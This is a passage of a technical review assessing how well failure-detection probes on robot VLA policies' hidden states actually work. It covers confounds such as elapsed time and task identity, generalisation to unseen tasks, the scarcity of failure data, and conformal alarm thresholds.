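On LIBERO, a plain clock (sₜ = t) would separate successes from failures perfectly, because only failures run to the time limit. To remove this advantage, Gu and colleagues compare all rollouts of a task at step T, the length of that task's shortest rollout. The clock then gives them all the same score, and its within-task ROC-AUC drops to 50%.

The correction is strict because at step T the fastest robot has only just finished, and many of the failures may not have begun. LIBERO scores computed this way probably understate how well the probe would do later in the rollout.

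But T differs between tasks, so in a pooled comparison the clock still acts as a task label. If T is 120 steps for task A in the earlier example and 200 for task B, the clock scores every rollout of B above every rollout of A and reaches the same 80% as before. The running total of the MLP version can also act as a task label, since it sums over more steps on longer tasks.

Gu and colleagues also describe the cut-off only for evaluation. If training uses complete rollouts, hidden states from late in a rollout come almost entirely from failures. In the OpenVLA data of Zhu and colleagues, all 751 successful and 649 failed rollouts were still running at step 60, but only 25 of the successful ones were still running at step 160 and seven at step 200. Their linear probe flagged 12.5% of the successes at step 60, 13 of the 25 still running at step 160, and four of the seven at step 200. Slow successes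 may really show more signs of trouble, but the false alarm rate would also rise if the probe had learned to associate late states with failure.

Choosing checkpoints as a fraction of the rollout makes elapsed time informative again, because it reveals the final length, which nobody knows while the robot is still working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this effect on a predictor that reads an agent's sequence of actions. It scored 63.0% a quarter of the way through each run, but 56.6% at a fixed turn where it had about as many actions to read. A predictor given only the final length scored 61.4%.

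Scoring every rollout at the same step rules out elapsed time as an explanation for a probe's results. Zhu and colleagues tested *SAFE*'s MLP this way, and it reached 72.9% after 30 actions and 80.6% after 60.

### Alarms at the first step

*SAFE*'s MLP caught 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO-10 with alarms at the first step, which Gu and colleagues present as forecasting failures well in advance. Recognising hard tasks could be enough to produce this result. π0-FAST failed in about 199 of 500 rollouts. If it failed 90% of the time on two of the ten tasks, an alarm on every rollout of those two tasks would catch 90 of the 199 failures, or 45%, and raise only ten false alarms among 301 successes. Gu and colleagues do not report π0-FAST's failure rate for each task, so this is only a possibility. The probe might instead recognise hard starting conditions within a task, such as a mug at the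 edge of the arm's reach.

Either way, the forecast could be correct, and in that sense it is foresight, but it is about the situation rather than the attempt. Someone who gets it can reword the instruction, move the mug or give the task to a person. It doesn't help them decide when to intervene, and once the alarm is on, the rest of the rollout can't trigger it again.

Repeating rollouts from the same start would separate information about the start from information about the individual attempt. π0 begins every action chunk from random noise, so attempts from the same start can end differently. If 18 of 20 attempts fail, a high failure score at the first step correctly reflects that this start usually leads to failure. The hidden states are nearly the same at the beginning of every attempt, so only a later score could distinguish the two successes from the 18 failures.

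Some failures show no visible sign for a long time. In one rollout that Zhu and colleagues describe, the robot made small movements with no obvious fault up to step 60, then barely moved from about step 68 until it ran out of time at step 180. Their probe estimated a 42% risk of failure at step 60, close to the overall failure rate of 46%. If the hidden states held no warning sign by then, an estimate near the base rate was reasonable, and an alarm that early could only have been based on the difficulty of the situation.

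Pre-onset labels, like whole-rollout labels, mark the first steps of a failed rollout as failure, which makes difficulty a useful feature for the probe. Onset-window labels reward a probe less for raising its score at the start. Podolinsky and colleagues compared pre-onset and onset-window labels on LIBERO-X, and the table shows how many points higher the early-detection area was with pre-onset labels.

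| Held-out set | Gain on seen tasks | Gain on unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tasks | 19.1 | 0.3 |
| New combinations | 19.4 | 10.4 |
| New skills | 21.4 | 13.5 |

The gain is always larger on seen tasks, as expected if the probe learns from pre-onset labels which training tasks and scenes tend to fail. Memorising tasks can't explain the 13.5-point gain on new skills, which could come from real warning signs or from signs of difficulty that different tasks share.

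### Equal numbers of successes and failures

In their real-robot experiment, Gu and colleagues made the failure rate the same for every task. They ran π0-FAST on a Franka arm and collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks, from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth. A score based only on the task gets a ROC-AUC of 50% on this data, even when rollouts from all tasks are pooled, because each task contributes equally to the failures and the successes. A score based only on elapsed time also gets 50%, because every rollout of a task ran for the same number of steps.

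They held out three tasks at random and repeated the experiment with five different splits. The table gives ROC-AUC (%) with standard deviations.

| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, MLP | 86.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 5.9 |
| Probe, LSTM | 77.3 ± 5.8 | 58.7 ± 4.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 80.4 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 4.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.5 ± 4.1 | 53.9 ± 5.1 |
| Token uncertainty, highest entropy | 59.2 ± 3.1 | 53.5 ± 3.2 |
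| Action consistency, one sample | 45.2 ± 3.7 | 38.0 ± 9.8 |

The MLP's 86.8% on seen tasks can't come from knowing which tasks fail often, so it must have learned something that differs between successful and failed attempts at the same task. But its margin above chance falls from 37 points to 14 on new tasks, so most of what it learned was specific to the training tasks.

A probe can learn task-specific signs of failure without relying on a task shortcut. If the robot has to put a marker in a cup, a marker still on the table at step 300 is a sign of failure, and a probe that has learned this detects a real failure. That knowledge doesn't help when the task is to unfold a cloth.

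Pooling may also exaggerate the fall. With equal numbers of successes and failures, differences in score between tasks no longer inflate a pooled ROC-AUC. They act as noise and lower it. Suppose the probe gives all rollouts of one unseen task higher scores than all rollouts of another. Cross-task pairs then come out right half the time, whatever happens within each task. For three unseen tasks, 2,700 of the 8,100 pairs are within-task. If the scores of the three tasks didn't overlap at all, a pooled 64.2% would correspond to a within-task ROC-AUC of

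3 × 64.2 − 2 × 50 = 92.6%.

If the scores of all three tasks were on the same scale, the within-task figure would be about 64%. The true figure could be anywhere in between. The MLP's scores probably differ in scale across tasks, because its running total can grow for 500 steps on the cloth task but only 200 on the button task. These differences would be a problem for a user who sets one alarm threshold for all tasks, but the fix would be to rescale the scores rather than look for better signs of failure.

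Starting positions can still differ between failures and successes when the tasks are balanced. If a marker far from the gripper is harder to grasp, distant markers will be more common among the 30 failures than among the 30 successes, and the probe can use the marker's distance to tell the two groups apart.

### New tasks, new combinations and new skills

How much performance a probe loses on new tasks should depend on how different they are from the training tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this on 218 LIBERO-X tasks with three kinds of held-out set. The mildest holds out 43 individual tasks, whose skills and objects can still appear in training. The next holds out 56 tasks that combine familiar skills, objects and locations in ways absent from training. The hardest removes a whole skill from training, such as stacking or pushing a button. They repeated this for each of eight skills,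 holding out between 9 and 59 tasks each time. On the real robot, they held out one of eight tasks at a time.

Each cell gives the early-detection area (%) on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. An uninformative score gets at most 20%, and less if its alarms tend to come after the onset.

| Held-out set | VLA-TuG | *SAFE*, LSTM | *SAFE*, MLP | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tasks | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 | 59.3 → 42.3 | 69.6 → 30.6 |
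| New combinations | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 53.7 → 46.2 | 64.4 → 22.3 |
| New skills | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 | 56.8 → 23.5 | 71.2 → 15.9 |
| New task, real robot | 47.6 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 25.1 | 40.1 → 20.2 | 43.0 → 19.6 |

Mahalanobis distance has the highest area of the four on seen tasks in two of the three LIBERO-X sets, and the lowest on unseen tasks in all three. It works like the nearest-neighbour score, but accounts for how much the training failures and successes vary in each direction. The distances are informative only while the hidden states of new rollouts fall in the same regions as those of old ones, and a new skill moves them elsewhere.

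*SAFE*'s MLP matches VLA-TuG on new tasks and new combinations, although it trains on whole-rollout labels, which don't mark when a failure begins. VLA-TuG does better only on new skills, where the MLP is barely above chance. The standard deviations over the eight skills are 7.0 points for VLA-TuG and 12.4 for the MLP, so VLA-TuG is probably better on new skills, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

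The areas don't fall steadily from the mildest held-out set to the hardest. Both VLA-TuG and the MLP did better on new combinations than on new tasks, though the new tasks should have been easier. Each set contained the same tasks in all three runs, and the failures in one set may just be easier to detect. With 43 new tasks and about ten rollouts of each, only around 2% of the pairs are attempts at the same task. A probe that had learned general signs of a hard task could therefore score well above 20% on unseen tasks too.

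The real-robot row doesn't have this weakness, because each run tests a single task, but it has the poorest results. VLA-TuG's 25.8% has a standard deviation of 11.6 points over 40 splits, and each split had only 12 to 14 successes for setting the threshold, so the estimate is noisy. It provides little evidence that the probe can predict failures on an unseen task.

Hide-and-Seek, the method of Park and colleagues, did far better on single unseen tasks on a real robot, with balanced accuracies of 91% and 97%. A score based only on the task would get 50% in that test too. The main difference between the two results is that balanced accuracy counts an alarm at any time, while the early-detection area counts only an alarm at or before the onset. Recognising a failed attempt seems to carry over to new tasks much better than predicting one, although the robots, tasks and probes also differed.

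### What a fall proves

If a probe performs worse on unseen tasks than on seen ones, this suggests that part of what it learned works only on the training tasks. That part might be task identity, task-specific signs of failure, or a score scale that fits only those tasks. The unseen tasks might also have failures that are harder to detect, such as when the robot reaches smoothly for the wrong object.

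Zhu and colleagues have more direct evidence that a classifier will learn the task instead of the failure when it can. Adding an embedding of the instruction to their action-only classifier lowered its ROC-AUC on held-out tasks from 77.5% to 65.7%. The embedding describes only the task, not the attempt, so the classifier must have learned which training instructions went with failure, and this made its predictions worse on the held-out tasks.

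Steady performance on held-out tasks wouldn't show that a probe had learned to detect failure either. In the same experiments, the type of scene alteration alone predicted failure well above chance on held-out tasks, although it contains no information about what the robot was doing. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for a changed layout to 77.5% for a moved camera, almost the same contrast as in the two-task example.

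### Controls that would settle it

Five controls would together separate the explanations:

- Report the within-task ROC-AUC beside the pooled one.
- Report the scores of a task-only and a time-only baseline on the same rollouts.
- Test on equal numbers of successes and failures for each task.
- Remove task information from the hidden states, for example by subtracting each task's average, and retrain the probe.
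- Repeat rollouts from identical starts and compare only those with each other.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the first two on language-model agents. They used ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks by two open models, and trained linear probes on the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks the probes were at chance, with an average ROC-AUC of 51.3% for one model and 50.9% for the other. A baseline with three inputs that measured only the length of the run so far beat the best probe by three to nine points on the pooled score, but it was also at chance within tasks. For the first model, the data could rule out a within-task ROC-AUC above roughly 55%, but not a weaker signal. The code repository could be identified from the hidden states, perfectly in the best case.

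The result may not carry over to robots. Ten turns is early in a software task, and a wrong edit may have no visible effect until much later, whereas a dropped pot shows in the next camera image. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that failures were easier to predict later in the run and in weaker models. For one group of older models, within-task ROC-AUC rose from 50.9% after one turn to 59.8% after ten. In a comparison of 17 models, ROC-AUC was 83.2% for the weakest and below 50% for the two strongest. VLAs fail often and visibly, so they resemble the weaker agents. If the pattern holds for robots, failures will become harder to predict as VLAs improve.

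No study of VLA probes appears to have run the full set, but several have run parts of it. Zhu and colleagues divided their rollouts into 70 groups, each with one task and one type of alteration. In 58 of them, the movement command changed more from step to step in the typical failure than in the typical success. Neither the task nor the type of alteration can explain that difference. But this result is about actions, and they did not report the same comparison for hidden states.

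*FailPatch* compares steps before and after the onset of failure within the same failed rollouts, which holds both the task and the start fixed. The ROC-AUC was 83% for the hidden states used to generate actions, 79% for visual features and 69% for the predicted actions. The paper doesn't include a time-only baseline.

In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to removing task information. Their probe reads a world model, a separate network that predicts future camera features from the current image and the planned actions, so the results don't apply directly to a VLA's hidden states. They rescaled the features within each task to a common mean and spread before training a linear probe, then rescaled the probe's scores in the same way. This removes any constant difference between tasks. It also requires a batch of rollouts from every test task, so it can serve as a control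 but can't be used on a robot facing a new instruction.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the features track elapsed time by measuring how well they separate early from late moments within successful rollouts alone. The ROC-AUC on LIBERO was 87%, so progress through the task is easy to read from the features. Extra training on matched pairs of successes and failures left that figure almost unchanged, at 86%. They conclude that the better separation of failures after this training did not come from encoding progress more strongly.

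Another test by Liu and colleagues, on a simulated two-armed robot, shows why the start of a rollout needs its own control. Their probe separated moments in failed rollouts from moments in successful ones with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%, and it already reached 99.7% in the earliest phase. If most mistakes happen after that phase, the two groups must have differed from the beginning, perhaps in their starting scenes or in how the rollouts were produced. Liu and colleagues collected failures by perturbing the simulator and by running half-trained policies, and either method could leave traces that a probe can detect.

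Computing a within-task ROC-AUC for *SAFE* would not require new robot time, because Gu and colleagues have published their Franka rollouts in *SAFE*'s repository, along with a set from OpenVLA on a WidowX arm. Each Franka task has 30 successes and 30 failures, which give up to 900 same-task pairs of a success and a failure. That is enough to tell whether the probe's 64.2% on unseen tasks is low because it detects failures poorly or only because its scores differ in scale between tasks.

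## How much labelled failure data a probe needs

The Franka data from *SAFE* include 390 failed rollouts, 30 for each of 13 tasks. Other probes have been trained on far fewer failures. The probe in *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case, trained on 452 rollouts of which only 16 had failed.

### Counting the data

The size of a training set is better measured in rollouts than in hidden states, because all the hidden states from one rollout share a single outcome. Failures are usually rarer than successes, so the number of failed rollouts limits how much a probe can learn about failure. The number of distinct tasks also matters, since a dataset with seven tasks contains only seven instructions, however often the robot repeats them. Rollouts with step-level annotation, such as a marked failure onset, take the most work to label, because a person or a video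 model has to review each one.

The table counts all four for the training sets only.

| Training set | Tasks | Rollouts | Failures | Rollouts with step-level annotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SAFE*, LIBERO-10, π0 | 7 | 210 | 31 | 0 |
| *SAFE*, LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 7 | 210 | 97 | 0 |
| *SAFE*, SimplerEnv, each robot | 3 | 198 | about 74 | 0 |
| Ma and colleagues, LIBERO-10, π0 | 3 | 90 | 17 | 13 to 23 |
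| Ma and colleagues, LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 3 | 90 | 42 | 13 to 23 |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues, LIBERO-Spatial, π0, unaltered scenes | 10 | 452 | 16 | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, altered LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA | 9 | 1,260 | 584 | 0 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 7 | 228 | 50 | all failures |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-X, GR00T | 159 to 209 | 1,030 to 1,360 | 600 to 780 | all failures |
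| Podolinsky and colleagues, real robot, GR00T | 7 | 227 | 145 | all failures |

Most of the failure counts are estimates based on average failure rates, so the true counts depend on which tasks are in the training split. The full LIBERO-X set has 2,180 rollouts, of which 1,258 failed.

The range for Ma and colleagues' annotations reflects the two ways they describe the amount, once as 15% of all rollouts from the seen tasks (22 or 23 of 150) and once as 15% of the training rollouts (13 or 14 of 90). They reduced annotation only for training. To evaluate their probes, they went through all 1,500 rollouts of the three VLAs frame by frame.

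### What more data has bought

Ma and colleagues pretrained on between 20% and 80% of the rollouts, annotated between 0% and 20%, and trained a separate model for each combination. More pretraining rollouts or more annotations improved step-level ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, but annotations helped much more, partly because the pseudo-labels used in pretraining are so poor for π0.

Annotations helped less with the other two VLAs. With π0-FAST, the MLP scored 73.3% both without annotations and after Ma and colleagues annotated randomly chosen rollouts. Annotating the most uncertain rollouts instead raised the score to 85.8%. With OpenVLA, the MLP scored 61.3% without annotations, 63.9% with random rollouts annotated and 63.0% with the most uncertain ones annotated.

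Ma and colleagues also trained an MLP on the annotated rollouts alone, without pretraining. On unseen π0-FAST tasks it reached a rollout-level ROC-AUC of 79.5%, ten points higher than *SAFE*'s MLP, which had rollout labels for all 90 training rollouts. So training on about 20 annotated rollouts can work better than training on 90 with rollout labels. But the same MLP scored nine points lower than *SAFE*'s for π0, and for OpenVLA it scored 41.1%, which is below chance.

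None of this shows the effect of adding tasks, because all the training rollouts came from three tasks. But Gu and colleagues trained *SAFE* on seven tasks, and Ma and colleagues retrained it on these three, so their results allow a rough comparison. The table shows rollout-level ROC-AUC (%) on unseen tasks, including results for single-sample action consistency, which involves no training.

| VLA | Detector | Three training tasks | Seven training tasks | Difference |
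| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | *SAFE*, MLP | 67.7 | 73.3 | 5.6 |
| π0 | *SAFE*, LSTM | 63.2 | 71.1 | 7.9 |
| π0 | Action consistency | 64.2 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| π0-FAST | *SAFE*, MLP | 69.5 | 80.4 | 10.9 |
| π0-FAST | *SAFE*, LSTM | 73.4 | 84.5 | 11.1 |
| π0-FAST | Action consistency | 73.3 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| OpenVLA | *SAFE*, MLP | 54.5 | 73.5 | 19.0 |
| OpenVLA | *SAFE*, LSTM | 57.2 | 72.5 | 15.3 |

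Probes score 6 to 19 points higher in the paper with four more training tasks. For π0 and π0-FAST, most of this difference must come from the protocol, such as which tasks were held out, because action consistency, a detector that needs no training, also differs by 5 to 8 points between the two papers. Subtracting that change leaves 0.4 to 3.2 points for the additional data. OpenVLA shows the largest differences, but the same check isn't possible there because its single actions never overlap.

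The LIBERO-X results don't show a large benefit from more tasks either. For GR00T, Podolinsky and colleagues trained on about 77 failures from seven LIBERO-10 tasks, and on about 660 failures from 175 tasks in the LIBERO-X split with new tasks. On unseen tasks, the early-detection area of *SAFE*'s LSTM was 51.2% with the small set and 40.4% with the large one. VLA-TuG's area also fell, from 47.4% to 40.2%, while *SAFE*'s MLP rose from 39.2% to 42.3%. The drops don't show that more data hurts, because LIBERO-X probably has failures that are harder to predict. But a probe can train on hundreds of failures and still miss most new ones before they happen.

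A proper learning curve would keep the test tasks fixed and vary one quantity at a time, for example by training on 100 failures drawn from 10 tasks, then from 40, then from 160. Podolinsky and colleagues have released the hidden states, labels and splits of their 3,180 simulated rollouts, so anyone could run this experiment without a robot.

### Noise in small tests

A shortage of failures also makes test scores unreliable. Gu and colleagues test on three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, or 150 rollouts. At π0's average failure rate, about 22 of these are failures and 128 are successes. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error of a ROC-AUC A from F failures and S successes:

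SE² = [A(1 − A) + (F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (F · S),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random failures both score above one random success, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the probability that one random failure scores above two random successes.

For A = 0.73, close to the MLP's score for π0, the standard error is 0.064, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.86. With 22 failures, even an unlimited number of successes would lower the standard error only to 0.061. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many failures.

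The formula treats rollouts as independent, but rollouts of the same task resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Gu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 11.9 points for this score across three splits, almost twice the 6.4 points that the formula gives. The extra variation probably comes from differences between the held-out tasks, so more rollouts of the same tasks wouldn't remove it.

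Two detectors tested on the same rollouts share some of this noise, so the difference between their scores can be more precise than either score. But if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 6.4 points, the same as for each score alone. A lead of three or four points on one such test is then little evidence that one detector is better.

Some tests are even smaller, such as Podolinsky and colleagues' held-out seen set for π0.5 on LIBERO-10. It has 35 rollouts per split, including about eight failures, so one failure changes the early true-positive rate by about 13 points. Larger tests can avoid this problem in simulation. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested on 2,406 rollouts per VLA, which would give a standard error of about one point.

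### Why failures are scarce

If a policy fails with probability p, collecting n failures takes n/p rollouts on average. The table gives the cost of 100 failures.

| Policy and benchmark | Failure rate | Rollouts for 100 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 46.3% | 216 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 14.8% | 676 |
| π0, LIBERO-Spatial | 4.2% | 2,390 |

Collecting the data in the last row would take 40 hours on a physical robot at one minute per attempt. Failures take longer to collect as the policy improves, because it fails less often. The collection also has to be repeated for each new version of the VLA, since a probe fits only one set of weights. Engineers could feed old recordings to the new model, but the new model might never get into the situations where the old one failed.

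Gu and colleagues left one SimplerEnv task out of their experiments because their version of π0 succeeded at it 98% of the time. Their Franka data are balanced between successes and failures, but balancing a dataset doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to collect the failures. If a robot succeeds at a task nine times in ten, it takes about 300 attempts to collect 30 failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues had the same problem with π0.5 and GR00T, which rarely fail on standard LIBERO. So they blocked part of the camera view in half of the 500 rollouts for each VLA, and got 110 failures for π0.5 and 169 for GR00T.

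Blocking the view also creates a new shortcut. Suppose, in the worst case, that all 110 of π0.5's failures occurred in the 250 rollouts with a blocked view. A score based only on whether the view was blocked would contain no information about how any attempt was going. It would still rank every failure above the 250 successes with a clear view and tie it with the 140 successes with a blocked view. Counting ties as half, its ROC-AUC would be (250 + 70) / 390 = 82%. The true figure depends on how many failures occurred with a clear view, which Podolinsky and colleagues do not report.

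### Altering scenes and instructions

*SAFECAST* applies the same idea more systematically. Rajaprakash and colleagues start from ordinary tasks and change one thing that shouldn't matter. In simulation, they add objects that the instruction doesn't mention and that don't block the robot's usual path, or they have ChatGPT paraphrase the instruction. "Pick up the black bowl" might become "grab the black bowl". On the real robot, they also use cluttered backgrounds, new objects and combined changes to scene and wording.

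They then run the frozen VLA again and record whether it succeeds. The rerun is necessary because the altered image or wording can change every later action, so the original label may be wrong.

Many of these new rollouts would be near-copies of each other. Rajaprakash and colleagues filter them out by comparing the gripper's paths with dynamic time warping, which aligns two movements even if one is slower. They reject a rollout if its average distance from an accepted one with the same task and outcome is below 0.02, or two centimetres if the positions are in metres.

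For π0 in simulation, this added 87 rollouts with 15 failures to the 452 with 16 failures, nearly doubling the number of failures. (*SAFECAST* also gives the number of added rollouts as 190.) For OpenVLA, it added 256 rollouts with 112 failures to 450 with 81 failures.

Rajaprakash and colleagues used the altered rollouts to train the probe and set its alarm threshold. They tested the probe in simulation on LIBERO-Plus, which varies scenes and instructions, and on a real Franka arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table compares the results with those of *SAFE* trained on unaltered rollouts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real failures) and the true-positive rate. All figures are percentages.

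| VLA and setting | Area, *SAFE* | Area, *SAFECAST* | F1, *SAFE* | F1, *SAFECAST* | F1, alarm on every rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0, simulation | 32.7 | 44.7 | 71.3 | 75.3 | 52.7 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 59.4 | 80.1 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 83.1 |
| π0, real robot | 26.3 | 38.1 | 40.9 | 54.1 | 73.2 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 55.0 | 66.6 | 74.8 | 80.5 | 76.5 |

Both measures improve in all four settings. The largest gain in area, for OpenVLA, has a p-value of 0.026, which is not significant after correction for the twelve comparisons that Rajaprakash and colleagues made.

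Rajaprakash and colleagues call the area "ROC-AUC", but it isn't comparable with the ROC-AUC in other papers. An ordinary ROC-AUC covers false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. They vary a target false-positive rate α from 0.1 to 0.9 and measure the area only between the false-positive rates that result, so a narrow range gives a small area however good the detector is.

The results for π0 in simulation show how misleading this can be. Rajaprakash and colleagues report that nearly all of these probes caught every failure at every α. When the true-positive rate is 100%, the area equals the width of the range of false-positive rates, and those rates can be calculated from the F1 scores. For *SAFE*, they run from 26.6% to 59.3%, a width of 32.7 points, which equals the published area. For *SAFECAST*, they run from 13.0% to 57.7%, a width of 44.7 points, which also equals the published area.

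At even stricter settings, *SAFE* and *SAFECAST* still caught every failure, with false-positive rates of about 15% and 7%. Their ordinary ROC-AUCs would therefore be at least 85% and 93%. The improvement is real, since false alarms at α = 0.1 fell by half, but the area greatly understates how well both probes did. The perfect true-positive rate may be partly due to elapsed time.

Setting a new threshold without retraining the probe also raised the area, from 32.7% to 43.8%. A larger area therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the scores separate failures from successes any better.

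F1 has a different weakness. When failures are common, a probe can score well by raising alarms often. About 58% of the real-robot test rollouts with π0 were failures, so raising an alarm on every rollout gives a precision of 58%, a true-positive rate of 100% and an F1 of 73.2%. No probe in that experiment reached that F1 at any α, but the probes could still be informative. With the same failure rate, a probe that catches 40% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes has an F1 of 54%, about the same as *SAFECAST*. Such a probe would still be a poor safety monitor, because it misses most failures.

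### Which alterations help

Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried coloured tables, different lighting, passive instructions and instructions such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Probes trained with all of these together generally did worse than probes trained with only extra objects and paraphrases. This may be partly because the researchers kept the number of training updates fixed, so the probe saw each rollout less often when the pool was larger.

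Combining visual and language changes gave the best F1 for both VLAs in simulation. For OpenVLA, the combination raised the best F1 from 92.2% with visual changes alone to 95.9%. For π0, however, it had the lowest area, at 28.2% compared with 46.9% for visual changes alone. F1 is probably the better measure here because the area depends so much on where the thresholds fall.

Simulated failures may also help on a real robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe for π0 entirely in simulation, then set its threshold with altered rollouts from the real robot. On real test rollouts it had an F1 of 52.3%, compared with 47.8% for a probe trained only on real data, and an area of 41.0% compared with 22.8%. This is surprising because they had fine-tuned the real robot's π0 separately, on 20 demonstrations, so its weights differed from those of the simulated robot's π0. The result is encouraging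 for anyone who can't collect hundreds of real failures, but neither probe was close to usable, since always raising an alarm would have given a much higher F1 of 73.2%.

### Recognising the alteration first

Zhu and colleagues also collected failures by altering scenes. They ran 20 rollouts for each of seven types of alteration on each of ten tasks. Unlike *SAFECAST*, their system explicitly identifies the alteration. Before the robot moves, one classifier predicts from the first image and the instruction whether the situation is unusual, and another identifies the type. The failure probe runs only if the first classifier detects something unusual.

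That first classifier has a ROC-AUC of 94.5%. At its fixed threshold, it detects 84.6% of altered situations and wrongly flags 6.2% of normal ones. It detects every moved camera, but only 72.5% of lighting changes and 61% of layout changes. The second classifier identifies the correct type 91% of the time.

The gate leaves some failures unmonitored. Zhu and colleagues measured their probe's 85.0% ROC-AUC on all 1,400 altered rollouts, whether or not the gate had flagged them. In use, the gate would not flag about 15% of those rollouts, so they would get no failure score. Most unaltered rollouts would get none either, although OpenVLA failed in 89 of Rajaprakash and colleagues' 500 unaltered LIBERO-Spatial rollouts. The gate's classifier also uses only the start of each rollout, so it would miss a light that goes out halfway through.

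This design suits a laboratory that knows which changes to expect, because its seven categories must be defined before training. *SAFECAST*, by contrast, needs no categories while the robot is operating. Neither method is guaranteed to work on a kind of change that was absent from its training data.

### Labels from a video model

A simulator automatically records whether an attempt succeeded, but not when or why it failed. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini to label the onset and mode of each failure and to describe what the robot was doing in each three-second window. This cost about one cent per failed rollout, and all their queries together, including some they didn't use, cost less than $50. Labelling is therefore a negligible expense once the rollouts exist.

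The accuracy of the labels is much less clear. Podolinsky and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators. They found that moving every failure onset in the test labels one or two seconds later left most rankings unchanged, but they didn't retrain the probes with the shifted labels. Real errors would also vary from rollout to rollout, with some onsets marked too early and others too late.

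The training and test labels also come from the same model. If Gemini tends to place missed grasps too early, a probe can learn that bias and score higher on the test because of it. Mistakes in the failure-mode labels would instead lower its measured accuracy, and might explain part of the mode head's low accuracy. The best available check on such labels is by Park and colleagues, whose raters mostly accepted the onsets that GPT-5.2 proposed, but that was a different model on different videos. Having two people independently label a hundred of the LIBERO-X failures would show how often Gemini is wrong and how closely humans agree.

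### Training without failures

A detector that learns from successes alone needs no labelled failures, which are scarce. FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, models the observations and planned actions of successful rollouts and treats a large departure from them as a sign of failure.

The published comparisons with VLA probes don't test *FAIL-Detect*'s methods trained on successes alone. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues applied the two strongest of these methods to the VLA's hidden states. They trained each one twice, once on successes and once on failures, and used the difference between the two models' outputs as the failure score. Even with the failure data, the better method, LogpZO, averaged 71.0% on unseen simulated tasks, seven points below *SAFE*'s MLP. Ma and colleagues also trained LogpZO on both successful and failed rollouts.

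Action consistency is a fairer reference point because it needs no failures. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, the MLP was about six points ahead of the single-sample version on unseen tasks. With Ma and colleagues' smaller training sets, the MLP was 3.5 points ahead for π0 and 3.8 points behind for π0-FAST, both well within the noise. Training on a few dozen failures from three tasks therefore gave the MLP almost no advantage over action consistency.

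Failure data helped more on harder tests. On unseen tasks with the real Franka, *SAFE*'s MLP scored about 11 points higher than the best method that used no failure data. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-X, the ten-sample version of action consistency had an early-detection area of 28.0% on new tasks and 21.5% on new skills. VLA-TuG, trained on at least 600 failures, reached 40.2% and 39.0%.

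## Setting the alarm threshold and what it guarantees

Scores from different probes aren't on a common scale, so researchers usually set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction instead of fixing it at a value such as 0.5. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use the ranks of scores in a calibration set and don't require assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

### The simplest rule

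The simplest version, which Podolinsky and colleagues call max-conformal, needs only successful rollouts. The user chooses α, the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The probe scores n successful calibration rollouts, and the user sorts their peak scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak score at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The rule assumes that a new successful rollout is exchangeable with the n calibration successes. Its peak score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The rollout causes a false alarm only if this score is above the threshold, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), at most α. The table shows the result for 13 calibration successes.

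| Target α | Rank k | Threshold | Probability of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10 | Fourth-highest peak | 4/14 = 28.6% |
| 20% | 12 | Second-highest peak | 2/14 = 14.3% |
| 10% | 13 | Highest peak | 1/14 = 7.1% |
| 5% | 14 | None | 0% |

For any α below 1/14, the threshold would have to be the 14th value in a list of 13, so it is set to infinity and the alarm never sounds. Podolinsky and colleagues had this problem on their real robot, where they had 12 to 14 successes for calibration.

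The guarantee covers only false alarms among successful rollouts, so an alarm that never fires would still satisfy it. Because the calibration set contains no failures, the rule can't bound how many failures the probe misses.

### A threshold that changes over time

A constant threshold suits a score that stays low in every successful rollout. For the running total in *SAFE*, a constant threshold high enough for the end of a rollout would miss early failures. Gu and colleagues compute their changing threshold with functional conformal prediction, which sets a separate value for each step:

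upperₜ = μₜ + hₜ.

Here μₜ is the average score of successful calibration rollouts at step t, and hₜ is a margin that is wider at steps where those scores vary more.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park and colleagues use 30% of the calibration successes to compute the average μₜ at each step t and a spread σₜ, the largest distance from μₜ after setting aside the most extreme rollouts. For each of the remaining 70%, they compute the largest value of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ over the whole rollout. The margin is hₜ = q · σₜ, where q is the (1 − α) quantile of these values.

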